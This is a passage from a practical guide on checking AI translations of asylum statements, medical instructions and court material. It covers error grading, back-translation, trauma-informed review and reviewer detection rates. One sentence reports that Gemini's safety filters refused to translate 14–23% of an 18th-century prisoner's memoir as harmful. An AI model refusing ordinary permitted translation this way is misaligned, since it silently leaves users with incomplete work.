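3. Compare the two line by line, in both directions. Looking for each source sentence in the translation reveals omissions. Looking for each translated sentence in the source reveals additions, such as the chatbot's closing offer in the letter that reached the British tribunal.
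4. Go through again for the details that do most damage when they are wrong, listed in the table below.
5. Mark each error and grade how serious it is.
6. Correct the errors and leave the rest alone. If the applicant contradicts himself, the translation must too. If the source is ambiguous, ask the person or add a note.
7. Decide whether the draft was worth correcting or whether to translate afresh from the source.
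8. Sign a statement of what was checked and how.

| Detail | A typical error | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The software translates a name, or spells it in two ways | Compare every name with the identity documents |
| Dates | 3/5 becomes March 5 instead of 3 May | Find out which order and calendar the writer uses |
| Numbers and doses | "2,5 mg" loses its decimal comma and becomes 25 mg | Check the figure, the unit and the frequency separately |
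| Negation | "Not" disappears or moves to another part of the sentence | List what the source denies, then look for each denial |
| Pronouns | "She" becomes "he", or "I" becomes "we" | Trace each pronoun to a person in the source |
| Kinship terms | An uncle becomes a parent | Draw the family tree |
| Sequence | An earlier event appears to follow a later one | Write a timeline from the source and compare |

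Some of these checks require more than a dictionary. In Dari, "mama" means a mother's brother. The Afghan calendar year starts in March and the years are counted from a different starting point, so 24 Asad 1400 is 15 August 2021, the day the Taliban entered Kabul. An applicant who fled that day but gave a date one day off could look as though she had invented her escape. Many speakers of Amharic, Tigrinya and Swahili count the hours from dawn, so "two o'clock" may mean eight in the morning, which matters when checking an alibi or timing a dose of insulin.

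ISO 18587 requires a translation company to assess beforehand whether a text suits AI translation, based on the system, language pair, subject and style. The reviewer often can't tell until the draft arrives. A practical method is to revise the first 200 words or so, then decide whether to continue. If a third of the sentences have had serious errors, or the work is going no faster than translating would, the reviewer should start again from the source. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, which payment can distort, because a reviewer on a low rate per word for correcting drafts loses money by discarding one. The contract should set the full translation rate for cases where a reviewer reasonably decides to start again.

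Advancing Justice – AAJC describes another option, in which a fluent speaker notes the major errors, tells the chatbot to fix them, repeats this as needed and then edits the final version. It also suggests giving the tool a list of names and recurring terms at the start. This method works well for a leaflet. But each new draft can introduce errors into sentences that were right before, so the reviewer has to do the line-by-line comparison on the last version, even after reading earlier drafts.

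Formatting can spoil a good translation, as when software laid out a Farsi worksheet from left to right. Under California Courts' *Model Translation Checklist* (2023), staff check the document again in its final format, have a bilingual proofreader do a final check, and store the translation with the original. For an AI translation, the file should contain the source, the unedited AI draft and the corrected version, since without the draft nobody can see what the reviewer changed. The signed statement should give the reviewer's name or staff number, the languages and variety, the tool, the date, whether the reviewer compared all or part of the text, and any unresolved questions.

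### Grading errors with MQM

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the standard scheme for grading translation errors. The reviewer marks each faulty word or phrase, identifies the type of error, such as a mistranslation, omission, addition or grammatical slip, and rates its severity. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses a scoring system in which a major error counts 5 points, a minor one 1 and a punctuation error 0.1. A higher total means a worse translation.

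The invented passage below, from a Guatemalan applicant's statement, contains deliberate errors. A good current model would probably avoid most of them in Spanish.

Source: "El 3/5/2024 llegaron tres hombres a la casa y me amenazaron otra vez. Mi esposa fue a la policía, pero no le quisieron recibir la denuncia. Quince días después mataron a mi primo hermano. Yo no vi quién disparó."

AI output: "On March 5, 2024 three men came to the house and threatened me. My wife went to the police, but they did not want to receive the complaint. Fifteen days later they killed my brother. I did not see who fired."

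| Source | AI output | What is wrong | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/5/2024 | March 5, 2024 | Guatemalans write the day first, so this is 3 May | Major | 5 |
| otra vez | (nothing) | Omission of "again", which removes an earlier threat | Major | 5 |
| primo hermano | brother | Mistranslation of "first cousin" | Major | 5 |
| no le quisieron recibir | did not want to receive | In this tense the Spanish means "refused to take" | Minor | 1 |
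| (none) | 2024 three men | Missing comma after the year | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| | | | Total | 16.1 |

The corrected translation reads, "On May 3, 2024, three men came to the house and threatened me again. My wife went to the police, but they refused to take her complaint. Fifteen days later someone killed my first cousin. I did not see who fired."

The reviewer also has a question that doesn't affect the score. "Mataron" can mean that the same three men did the killing, or only that somebody did. The AI output uses "they", which, combined with the next sentence, makes the applicant seem to accuse people he didn't see. "Someone" would leave open who did the killing, and the reviewer should ask the applicant what he meant before he signs.

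Each of the AI's sentences reads normally in English. The harm would come at the interview, when the applicant says the men came in May, mentions a brother who is alive, and describes an earlier threat that his written statement leaves out. An officer could mistake each of these for a lie.

The total hides this kind of danger. Sixteen small faults of style would score 16, almost the same as this passage. If the passage's errors were the only ones in a 2,000-word statement, the score would be about 0.8 points per 100 words, which would look excellent in a manager's report. MQM totals are useful for comparing tools, or for comparing one tool's output in two languages. A reviewer deciding whether someone may rely on a particular translation should count critical errors separately and allow none, whatever the total.

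Reviewers will also disagree about grades. The police refusal is a minor error if one considers only the wording, but arguably a major one because an asylum claim can depend on whether the police were willing to protect the applicant. Almaghout and colleagues compared repeated human marking of the same translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, agreement was 0.51 when reviewers only had to mark overlapping stretches of text as wrong. When they also had to agree on severity, it was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Agreement was lower still in low-resource languages. Many of the disputed points were small flaws in long, nearly perfect texts, so the figures don't mean that reviewers miss half of all dangerous errors. But with this much disagreement, a manager can learn nothing from a small difference between two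 MQM scores, and there is reason to have two people revise an asylum account independently when the organisation can afford it.

### Back-translation, a second AI and automatic scores

Staff who can't read a language often check a translation by having software turn it back into English. This back-translation sometimes exposes a dangerous error, and it would probably have exposed the instruction to keep taking the kidney medicine. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues gave doctors AI translations of emergency department instructions and asked which they would show a patient. Automatic quality estimates improved the doctors' decisions about when to rely on a translation, but often missed clinically harmful errors. Back-translation helped the doctors catch more of these errors.

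A clean back-translation does not prove that a translation is accurate, because an error can disappear when the text is translated back. If software translates "hold your medicine", meaning stop taking it for now, into Spanish as "sostenga su medicamento", it tells the patient to keep the medicine in his hand, but the Spanish translates back to "hold your medicine" and looks correct. If a Dari sentence about a woman becomes "he" in English, translating it back gives the same genderless Dari pronoun and hides the error. A correct translation can also sound strange when translated back and cause a needless delay.

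The direction of translation also affects who can check a back-translation. A doctor can compare it with the English original. An asylum officer starts with a text in Pashto, so the back-translation is also in Pashto, and only the applicant or another Pashto speaker can judge it. It then makes more sense to have a person read the account back to the applicant.

Organisations can also ask another AI model to look for errors, but the models that Almaghout and colleagues tested were poor at finding omissions. Measured against human marking, the best of the four scored 0.30 for omissions and the others between 0.06 and 0.15, while people scored 0.36 against one another. The models also had trouble detecting output in the wrong language or variant, such as Iranian Farsi for an Afghan patient. They were older or cheaper than the best models now available, which would probably do better. A second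 model may still have the same weaknesses as the one that wrote the draft. For example, if both assume that dates are in the American order, the second will not flag a date wrongly translated as March 5.

In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), an AI judge's ratings of translations closely followed those of native speakers, with a correlation above 0.86 in French and Indonesian and of at least 0.73 in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian, where 1 is a perfect match. Older automatic measures, including COMET, had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.62. AI judges are therefore useful for ranking translations by quality. But their overall ratings can agree well with those of native speakers even when they miss a serious one-word error, such as "cousin" translated as "brother".

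Some software learns to predict the score that human graders would give. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two Google systems. One predicts quality scores, and the other marks suspect words and labels the type and severity of each error. Marking the exact words is much harder than scoring. Almaghout and colleagues report that in a 2025 international comparison, the best automatic systems reached 9% to 13% on a strict measure of overlap with human marking, compared with 47% for people.

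All these tools can help a reviewer decide where to look. A hospital with 40 sheets waiting can send the lowest-scoring ones to the reviewer first, as long as the others are reviewed too. Suspicious sentences deserve a second reading. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people who saw an AI's suggestions marked 1.6 errors per segment of text, compared with 0.5 without them. The experimenters also saved 24% of their budget by skipping segments in which the software found no errors. That saving is sensible when comparing translation systems, but a skipped segment of an asylum statement might be the one in which the translation omitted "again".

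The reviewer should finish comparing the translation with the original unaided before looking at the AI's suggestions. Someone who starts with a list of five highlighted phrases will probably check those five carefully and hurry through the rest. If the reviewer reads the list afterwards, it can only add to what they have found. The organisation must also have approved the AI tool for confidential text.

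### Live speech

In its rules on AI interpreting at meetings with outsiders, set out by Pujari (2026) in *External facing*, the World Health Organization acknowledges that real-time interpreting "prevents human review". It still allows AI tools at these meetings, with supervision and editing, if its language staff have tested and approved them. Spulak is stricter about courts, advising them never to use AI translation in the courtroom and to limit it elsewhere to brief, simple exchanges. The American Translators Association, whose members have an obvious interest in the question, considers AI interpreting very useful for ordering pho in Hanoi but not a solution to a shortage of interpreters in courts and hospitals.

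When staff use an app, they have to build the checks into the conversation. Before starting, they should know which interpreter or telephone line could take over and whether someone who speaks the language is available. Spulak passes on advice from the SAFE-AI Task Force, an interpreting industry group, that people should be able to refuse the AI and trust that a human will come promptly, and that they should be able to switch to a human at any point. Staff should explain these options with a professionally translated card or recording, because the app could mistranslate the explanation.

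It helps if the speaker says one sentence or asks one question at a time, then waits for the translation and an answer before going on. If a nurse says "take two of these, but only one if you feel dizzy, and none with alcohol", the app could mistranslate any of the three instructions, and the nurse won't know which one the patient misunderstood.

Staff should then confirm the important facts without using the app. They can write the dose in figures, point to the date on a calendar, or ask the patient to put tonight's tablets on the table. Asking "Do you understand?" is nearly useless, because people say yes out of politeness or fear. Repeating a fact through the app is also a weak check, since the app may make the same mistake again.

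A simple conversation can become serious without warning. Spulak contrasts asking where the bathroom is with asking where to file court papers, since a wrong answer to the second could make someone miss a deadline. Staff need a short list of reasons to stop and call an interpreter, including symptoms, medicines, consent, a signature, violence, fear of going home, and two misunderstandings in a row. The SAFE-AI Task Force's *SAFE-AI and CoSET Unveil Landmark Toolkit to Guide Responsible Adoption* announces a scoring system for deciding when to bring in a qualified interpreter, and purchasing advice that suppliers should provide human backup. A score is useful when an organisation writes its rules, but an officer is more likely to remember the short list during a conversation.

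With the person's agreement, the organisation should record both speakers and the app's spoken output. A transcript alone isn't enough, because it may repeat the app's speech recognition errors. The reviewer should listen to the original speech in both languages while staff can still act on a correction, starting with the passages about doses, dates and decisions. The organisation should tell everyone who relied on a wrong translation, including patients who have already gone home with their tablets. People in detention may say less about an officer if they think the officer's colleagues will listen to the recording, so the organisation should keep these recordings away from detention staff. It should also offer an interpreter to anyone who doesn't want to be recorded.

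### Time and cost

Translators often plan on about 300 words an hour when translating carefully from scratch, and about 1,000 when revising a colleague's finished translation. Both figures are rules of thumb, and handwriting, bad scans or a rare dialect can easily halve them. In the study by Brewster, Tse and colleagues, correcting an AI draft took less than half as long as translating from scratch. At the ratio they measured, someone who translates 300 words an hour could revise about 700 words an hour of a usable AI draft.

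The table applies these speeds to a 2,000-word asylum statement, assuming a fee of $50 an hour and half the speed for a poor draft.

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translation from scratch by one person | 6.7 | $333 |
| Translation from scratch, then revision by a second person | 8.7 | $433 |
| Bilingual revision of a usable AI draft | 2.9 | $143 |
| Bilingual revision of a poor AI draft | 5.7 | $286 |

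These costs are in line with the San Francisco prices that Mission Local reported. At those prices, a statement of this length would cost $160 to $400, assuming 250 words a page.

The second row is the fairer comparison for high-stakes work. Tomedes' *What is ISO 17100*, a translation company's guide, says the standard makes bilingual revision compulsory even for human translations, and clients can't waive it. An AI draft with one reviewer saves about two-thirds of the cost, but only one person has read the source. Adding a second reviser at 1,000 words an hour would raise the cost to $243, still well below $433. A second reviser would be a good use of part of the saving for an asylum statement, once tests have shown that the tool produces usable drafts of such accounts.

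If the draft is poor, most of the saving disappears, and the reviewer has the harder job of finding errors in a text full of them. Stopping after the first 200 words limits the loss to about half an hour's work, or $30, which is small compared with the hours a reviewer could spend trying to fix the rest.

Few institutions have published figures. The National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation* describes how the court in Orange County, California, adapted a Microsoft translation tool and hired certified translators and interpreters to check quality and track errors. The paper reports lower costs and faster turnaround but gives no amounts. The court started with Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages in greatest demand there, and its results may not apply to a language with only three known reviewers in the country.

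Florencia Russ, a certified translator quoted by Thomson Reuters, says that courts may have to postpone hearings when no translator or interpreter is available, which leaves people waiting longer. An agency can shorten the wait by keeping a list of tested reviewers and agreeing rates and response times in advance. Many translators charge a minimum fee, so a four-line grievance can cost as much as a full page. The agency can lower the price by sending non-urgent grievances in batches, but it should send urgent ones at once, even at the minimum fee.

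The time needed to review live speech is harder to reduce. Reviewing a recording takes at least as long as the conversation lasted, and often twice as long, because the reviewer pauses to replay passages and make notes. For a 15-minute medical appointment, a bilingual reviewer would need 15 to 30 minutes after the patient has left. A telephone interpreter would have needed about 15 minutes and could have caught misunderstandings while the patient was still in the room. An organisation that expects to review whole conversations will usually do better to book an interpreter in the first place.

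## How to review the words of traumatised people

A torture survivor's account may break off, jump between years or avoid naming what happened. Translators normally aim for clear, orderly English, which can misrepresent such an account. The reviewer has to keep these features while correcting the software's errors, and should avoid making the survivor recount the events again without good reason.

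### Trauma-informed practice

In *Trauma-Informed Approaches and Programs*, the US federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) defines a trauma-informed organisation as one that realises how widespread trauma is, recognises its signs, builds that knowledge into policies and procedures, and actively tries not to retraumatise people.

The National Institute of Corrections' *Trauma-Informed Approach* reproduces SAMHSA's 2014 framework, which advises organisations to expect trauma in anyone they serve. For translation, this means that reviewers handle every asylum account with the same care and keep a person's broken sentences as they are, whether or not that person has proved they were tortured.

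The framework has six principles. SAMHSA wrote them for services of all kinds, and the right-hand column applies them to translation.

| Principle | Rule for translation |
|---|---|
| Safety | Ask what would make the person feel safe, including who may be in the room and who may read the file |
| Trustworthiness and transparency | Say that software wrote the draft, who will check it and who will see it |
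| Peer support | Offer the company of a trusted friend or another survivor, but don't use that person as the interpreter |
| Collaboration and mutuality | Treat the person as the authority on what they meant |
| Empowerment, voice and choice | Let the person choose the interpreter's gender where possible, refuse an app, and stop at any time |
| Cultural, historical and gender issues | Use a reviewer who knows how people in that community talk about rape, family and the authorities |

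SAMHSA's current page omits the last principle. Organisations that translate should keep it anyway, because a reviewer who takes an indirect reference to rape literally can remove any mention of it from an asylum claim.

### How trauma affects an account

Saadi, Hampton and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers*, studied 193 reports clinicians wrote for people seeking asylum or similar protection. The clinicians recorded memory loss in 40 of the reports (21%). People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or depression had about three times the odds of memory loss. The sample wasn't representative, and the study counted only problems a clinician had written down.

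Some people had gaps in their memories. A woman from Myanmar didn't know what her captors had used to injure her, because she was wearing a hood. Others lost the order of events. A 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo described separate attacks over several years as if they had happened within a few months. An Ethiopian woman stared, went quiet and held her body rigid, which the clinician recognised as dissociation, a feeling of being cut off from oneself or one's surroundings. An officer could mistake such silence, or a flat tone, for indifference.

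People with PTSD or depression may also remember events in general terms, as Herlihy and Turner (2015) explain in *Untested assumptions*. A man may say "the soldiers used to beat us" and be unable to describe one particular night. If the software turns "used to beat" into "beat", he appears to be describing a single attack, and the officer may ask for its date.

Shame leads people to leave things out or describe them indirectly. *Refugee blues* cites research by Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin in which survivors of sexual violence found it harder to disclose personal information in British asylum interviews and were more likely to dissociate. In Spanish, a woman who says that men "me faltaron al respeto", literally "disrespected me", may mean that they sexually assaulted her. The Helen Bamber Foundation (2023), a British charity, reports that people who had committed violence or betrayed others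 often hid it at a first meeting. Some also feared traffickers, or suspected that British officials were working with the government they had fled.

AI can create further gaps by refusing to translate violent passages. In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) used Google's Gemini to translate the memoir of an 18th-century Ottoman prisoner of war. Gemini's safety filters flagged 14% to 23% of the manuscript as harmful and left passages untranslated. Newer models may behave differently, but the reviewer should still check first that the most violent passages are all there.

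### Why honest accounts change

In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (2002), the best-known study of refugees' memories, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner interviewed 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees in England twice, three to 32 weeks apart. All had received protection through a UN group programme without having to tell their stories, so they had no obvious reason to invent anything. Each refugee described one traumatic event and one ordinary one, answered 15 set questions about each, and rated every detail as central or peripheral to the experience.

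Every interviewee's account changed between the two interviews. For every 100 pieces of information given at the first interview, the second contained an average of 32 discrepancies, counting new details as well as altered ones. One man said at one interview that the military police had "slapped around" his group and at the other that they had "badly beaten" them. Peripheral details changed more than central ones. Among people with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, a longer wait between interviews was strongly correlated with more discrepancies (0.70), but the others showed no such pattern.

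The effect of waiting is less certain than the basic finding. The researchers hadn't planned to test it, and the Bosnians waited 159 days on average and the Kosovans 29, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The refugees also spoke through an interpreter, who may have caused some of the discrepancies.

El-Jamal, Al Barathie and Karam (2026) also found frequent changes in *Inconsistency in trauma reporting*. They asked 296 Beirut hospital workers about traumas they had experienced before the city's 2020 port explosion, then asked again more than a year later. About 72% reported a different total number of traumas the second time, with increases and decreases about equally common. The paper calls the increases "exaggeration", but the researchers had no independent record of the events, so they couldn't know which answer was right.

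Contradictions can still be informative. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled the same event twice. Details they gave both times were 95% accurate, details they remembered only the second time were 87% accurate, and details that contradicted each other were 49% accurate. An officer is therefore right to ask about a contradiction, though it may be an honest mistake. Mistranslation is especially harmful here because it can turn a detail the applicant has always given consistently into a contradiction.

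Officials rely heavily on checking applicants' statements for contradictions. Herlihy and Turner cite a 2005 study which found that this was the most common rule of thumb among members of the Swedish Migration Board. *Psychological assumptions underlying credibility assessments in Finnish asylum determinations* (Skrifvars, Sui and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 real cases and found that officials' assumptions about truthful applicants only partly matched the research on memory and trauma.

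### From a mistranslation to a finding of dishonesty

Suppose a Honduran woman dictates her asylum statement into an app. A good current model might translate her words correctly.

1. She says in Spanish that the attack happened "around March, or maybe already Holy Week". She goes on, "they grabbed us, they grabbed me there", and says that the men "me faltaron al respeto".
2. The AI produces a smooth sentence: "In March, they grabbed us there and insulted me."
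3. At her interview two years later, she manages to say plainly that the men raped her. She says that she was alone and that it was around Holy Week. A human interpreter translates all of this correctly.
4. The officer compares the two versions. Holy Week fell in April that year, so the month seems to have changed. The people present have changed too, and an insult has become a rape.
5. The officer asks why she has changed her story. She doesn't know what the English statement says, so the question confuses her. She hesitates and starts to cry, and the officer writes that she avoided the question.
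6. The officer decides that she isn't credible and then doubts the parts of her account that the AI translated correctly.

When deciding whether to believe an asylum seeker, a US judge may rely on an inconsistency even if it isn't central to the claim, and may also consider the applicant's demeanour and responsiveness. In the Second Circuit's *Sun v. Garland* (2023), an immigration judge had disbelieved a Chinese Christian largely because the dates of his introduction to Christianity, his baptism and his first detention seemed inconsistent. The English translation of his statement was wrong. He had written the dates in numerals in the Mandarin original, so the appeal judges could see that they matched his testimony. The immigration judge had also held his long pauses against him, though he seems to have paused over the dates that the judge had got wrong. The appeal court sent the case back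 five years after the original refusal.

Words for parts of the body cause similar trouble. In the Ninth Circuit's *Mbueno-Vita v. Blanche* (2026), an Angolan opposition supporter said police had struck his leg with a rifle, but his ankle, knee and foot also appear in the record. The immigration judge decided these accounts couldn't all be true. The transcript shows that the interpreting was going badly. When the applicant struggled to describe the rifle, the government's lawyer asked whether he meant a bow and arrow. The appeal court called the differences trivial and ordered the immigration authorities to treat his testimony as credible.

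A month earlier, in *Perez-Ramos v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit had decided the case of a Mam speaker who said that attackers had raped her and poured boiling water on her son. Her written statement said "leg", but her testimony, relayed through Spanish, said "foot". The judges noted that photographs and a clinic's report showed a burn on the lower leg, and thought a translation error might explain the difference. Some languages use one word for both, such as Russian "noga" and Swahili "mguu", so two competent interpreters can choose different English words.

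None of these three opinions mentions AI, but they show what happens when two English versions disagree, whether a person or a machine produced the first. The best-known AI example is the case of an Afghan woman whose "I" became "we". According to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, she had said in interviews that she went through one event alone, but her written statement seemed to place other people with her, and the judge rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. A translator interviewed by OPB described what seems to be the same case, but said the language was Dari, while the other report says Pashto. Respond Crisis Translation, whose translators are the source for the case, says she eventually won after they intervened.

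All the applicants in these cases had someone to challenge the error. Sun also had his original statement, which a person who dictates to an app may not have, and Perez-Ramos had photographs.

### What to preserve and what to flag

The reviewer should keep hesitations, repetitions, vague dates and changes of tense or pronoun, even when they make the English awkward. These invented examples show how.

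| In the source | Tidied version | What the reviewer should write |
|---|---|---|
| "Around March, or maybe already Holy Week" | In March | Around March, or maybe already Holy Week |
| "They grabbed us, they grabbed me there" | They grabbed us there | They grabbed us, they grabbed me there |
| "Me faltaron al respeto" | They insulted me | They disrespected me, with a separate note that the phrase can refer to sexual assault |
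| Russian "noga" | Foot | Leg or foot [one word in Russian] |
| "He took me to the room and..." | He took me to the room | He took me to the room and... [stops speaking] |

The separate note about sexual assault should go first to the applicant's lawyer, or to a trained interviewer if there is no lawyer. The reviewer may have guessed wrong, and a guess in the official record could contradict what the applicant says later. The reviewer should never supply a missing date, name an attacker the applicant did not name, or rearrange events into chronological order. A timeline can help the officer, but the reviewer should put it on a separate page under their own name.

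When there is a recording, the reviewer can note sounds and silences, such as "cries" or "silent for nine seconds", without interpreting them. *Linguistic, psychological and epistemic vulnerability in asylum procedures* (Määttä, Puumala and Ylikomi, 2020) compares video of three Finnish asylum interviews with the written records. According to one record, a Georgian man was crying and wanted to take a break. That description makes him look more in control than he was in the video, where he covers his face, struggles with the door and leaves the room while the officer looks mostly at her screen.

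These rules don't always help the applicant. A reviewer who smooths over a real contradiction has also altered the evidence.

### Reading the account back

In a read-back, someone reads the recorded account to the applicant in their own language so that they can correct it. The reader must translate aloud from the English text that officials will use. If the reader reads out the original instead, the applicant will recognise their own words and approve them, and any errors in the English will remain. A second interpreter is the best reader, because the person who prepared the translation may unconsciously read out what they meant to write.

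The organisation should ask the applicant beforehand, in private, whether they want a male or female interpreter, and whether the interpreter should be in the room or on the telephone. The psychologist Jane Herlihy has pointed out that immigration services expect women to disclose rape to male officers, sometimes through male interpreters, and that men who have been raped must disclose it too. If no female interpreter is available locally, one in another country may be available by telephone. Relatives should normally wait outside, since a husband may not know what happened to his wife.

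Many applicants will hesitate to contradict an official. The reader can explain that the aim is to find mistakes in the translation, then announce a practice mistake, such as the wrong colour for the applicant's coat, and ask the applicant to correct it. The reader then checks names, places and dates with the applicant. Before each difficult passage, the reader says briefly what it covers and asks whether the applicant wants to hear it now, listen to a recording of it in private, or check only certain sentences.

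When the applicant says that something is wrong, the reader should ask "What should it say?" and write down the answer. Asking "What happened then?" invites the applicant to tell the whole story again. Suggesting an answer is also risky. In one of the Finnish interviews, an Iraqi woman described a blow, and the interpreter asked whether her husband had hit her in the face. She said he had pushed her. The interpreter told the officer that her husband had hit her in the face and that she had fallen against a door, although she had said it was a wall.

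Both details are in the written record, although staff read it back to her at the end of a three-and-a-half-hour interview. The authorities believed her, so the errors did no visible harm. But an exhausted person may approve anything to leave, so it is usually better to hold the read-back on another day. Reading out a 2,000-word statement takes about 20 minutes, but corrections and breaks can easily stretch the session to an hour or more.

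A read-back in Dari, like back-translation, can hide a wrong "he" or "she", so whoever reads the text back has to ask the applicant whether the person was a man or a woman. The file should keep the old and new wording and record whether the applicant corrected the translation, corrected their own memory or added something new. Otherwise an officer may mistake a corrected translation for a change in the applicant's story. Whether an applicant has a legal right to make such corrections depends on the procedure.

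### Checking without making people relive events

A thorough check can mean questioning an applicant repeatedly about a traumatic event. Each retelling may differ from the last, giving officials more differences to compare. The reviewer should therefore do as much as possible without the applicant. Two reviewers can compare the recording with the translation as many times as they like. The reviewer can then list the remaining questions and ask only those whose answers could affect the decision. For example, if the word for a car's colour is ambiguous, the reviewer can usually leave it ambiguous and add a note.

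Some questions have to be asked even if they may distress the applicant. If a phrase might mean rape, failing to ask about it could lead to her being refused protection. Someone she has agreed to speak to should ask the question, and she should be free to answer later or through her lawyer. *Assessing asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented migrants*, which advises clinicians, recommends checking frequently that one has understood, and warns that breaks may be necessary and that one session is often too short for a full account.

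Talking about traumatic events isn't always harmful. In the reports that Saadi and colleagues studied, a Malaysian woman said the clinician's interview was helping her remember details. If a possible error can't be checked without going through the events again, the applicant should decide how much to go through, after someone has explained what could happen if the possible error stays in the record.

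### When a machine may be easier to talk to

Some people may prefer to speak through an app rather than an interpreter from their own community, who may know their family. A gay man may fear that an interpreter from his country will despise him or tell others.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people answer health-screening questions from a virtual interviewer. Those who believed software controlled the interviewer reported less fear of disclosing, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a person controlled it. However, the participants weren't seeking asylum, and no government would use their answers to decide whether to deport them.

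An applicant who distrusts the state may distrust its tablet even more than its interpreter. Other evidence suggests that trust in people matters. In *The texture of narrative dilemmas*, professionals who worked with asylum seekers in Britain said that people revealed traumatic events gradually, as they came to trust a professional or after they received permission to stay. *Experiences of asylum interviews by asylum officials, interpreters and asylum seekers* reports that three-quarters of the asylum seekers in a Finnish survey had difficulty sharing their experiences even with human interpreters, so having a person present isn't enough to make people comfortable speaking. The Iraqi woman, however, seems to have found her story easier to tell because her interpreter followed her closely, even though he introduced errors.

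An organisation can let applicants speak to a machine in private and still have a person check the translation. The applicant records the account alone, in their own language, on a secure device. A reviewer in another city or country then works from the recording, if the applicant has agreed to that reviewer. Staff must explain beforehand that people will hear the recording, because someone who thinks they are confiding only in software hasn't agreed to let a stranger listen.

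### Protecting the reviewers

People who repeatedly hear about torture can develop nightmares, intrusive images and other symptoms like those of PTSD. Psychologists call this secondary traumatic stress. *Secondary Traumatic Stress of Interpreters Working in Psychotherapy* (Herold, Schreyer and Rosner, 2026) surveyed 63 interpreters in Germany and gives two figures for the share with clinically significant symptoms, 14% and 17%. An earlier study of interpreters at a German reception centre, cited in *Medical Clerkship in a State Registration and Reception Center for Forced Migrants*, found a share of 21%.

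Herold and colleagues' survey found more symptoms among interpreters who had been refugees or who identified strongly with clients from their own culture. These interpreters may also be the only people who understand the applicant's dialect. The survey was small and many people abandoned it, so it can't establish what caused the symptoms. *Mental Health and Work Experiences of Interpreters in the Mental Health Care*, a review of earlier research, found that some interpreters' distress eased with time and that some came to find the work fulfilling.

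These studies covered interpreters, who face the client. A reviewer can pause at any time, but may work alone and replay a recorded account of a rape several times to catch one word. AI can also make the work more distressing. A reviewer who corrects AI drafts instead of translating from scratch can read more than twice as much about torture in a day, and if software handles the menus and appointment letters, the reviewer loses the easier work between distressing texts.

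Distress can also make the review worse. Herold and colleagues cite research in which distressed interpreters avoided painful material or became overwhelmed, and their interpreting got worse. A distressed reviewer may hurry through a description of torture, which is often the passage that matters most to the claim.

A manager should limit the hours a reviewer spends on traumatic accounts and alternate them with routine documents. Two or three hours a day would be a cautious starting point, but this is a judgement, not a tested threshold. Each file should carry a short description of its contents, so that a reviewer who survived rape can decline a rape case before opening it. Reviewers should be able to decline without giving a reason or losing pay. A language's only reviewer cannot easily decline, so the organisation needs a second, perhaps shared with another agency.

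Reviewers, including freelancers, also need paid time to talk to a supervisor who understands trauma. Freelancers often have no colleagues to turn to. Only about half of the interpreters in the German survey had access to supervision, and those who received it averaged less than 90 minutes in six months. The survey didn't find that working conditions, including supervision, predicted symptoms, but the interpreters had so little supervision that it could hardly have shown whether regular sessions help. Supervisors should also ask about mistakes, because a reviewer who has started skipping painful passages may not notice.

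## How to tell whether review catches the errors

A reviewer who returns a translation with nine corrections may have found all of its errors or only half. To judge a review, an organisation needs to know the detection rate, the share of critical errors that the reviewer finds.

Suppose a hospital produces 500 AI translations a month and 6% of them, or 30, each contain a critical error. A reviewer who finds 85% of these errors leaves about five dangerous documents, and one who finds half leaves 15. In both cases the hospital can truthfully say that a qualified person checked every page. The hospital could also keep the weaker reviewer and cut the 15 to five by switching to a tool that makes a critical error in 2% of documents. The share of documents that stay dangerous is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses, so the hospital has to measure both.

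### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors. Someone who has just read forty good drafts expects the next one to be good too, and reads it faster. Better software could make this worse, because critical errors become rarer as tools improve. In simulated baggage screening, psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare.

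Anchoring is a separate problem, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. In the Guatemalan statement discussed earlier, the AI translated "primo hermano" (first cousin) as "brother". A reviewer who has already read "brother" may see "hermano" in the Spanish and accept the translation. A human translator's draft could mislead the reviewer in the same way, so telling reviewers to distrust machines won't prevent anchoring. Having them read the source before the translation should help more.

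Someone who reads only the English cannot find the error about the cousin. An organisation that checks translations only by reading the output should assume it will catch almost none of the fluent errors like this one.

### What the experiments found

In the experiment by Mehandru and colleagues, back-translation exposed more of the harmful errors than automatic quality estimates did. Sixty-five doctors who knew no Chinese decided whether to give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from discharge instructions, first without help and then again with one of two aids. Thirty saw an automatic label rating the translation, and 35 saw a back-translation.

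Bilingual doctors judged that nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate to life-threatening risk. The software gave two of these nine its best label and five its middle label, which was for translations that kept most of the meaning. A doctor who held back only the translations with the worst label would have handed over seven of the nine.

The experiment probably made the doctors more alert than they would be at work, because the researchers chose difficult sentences and 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate, a far higher share than doctors would normally see. But the researchers also told the doctors to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more willing to hand over a doubtful translation. The decision whether to hand over a machine translation was realistic, since about three in ten of the doctors said they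 used Google Translate at least monthly when writing discharge instructions.

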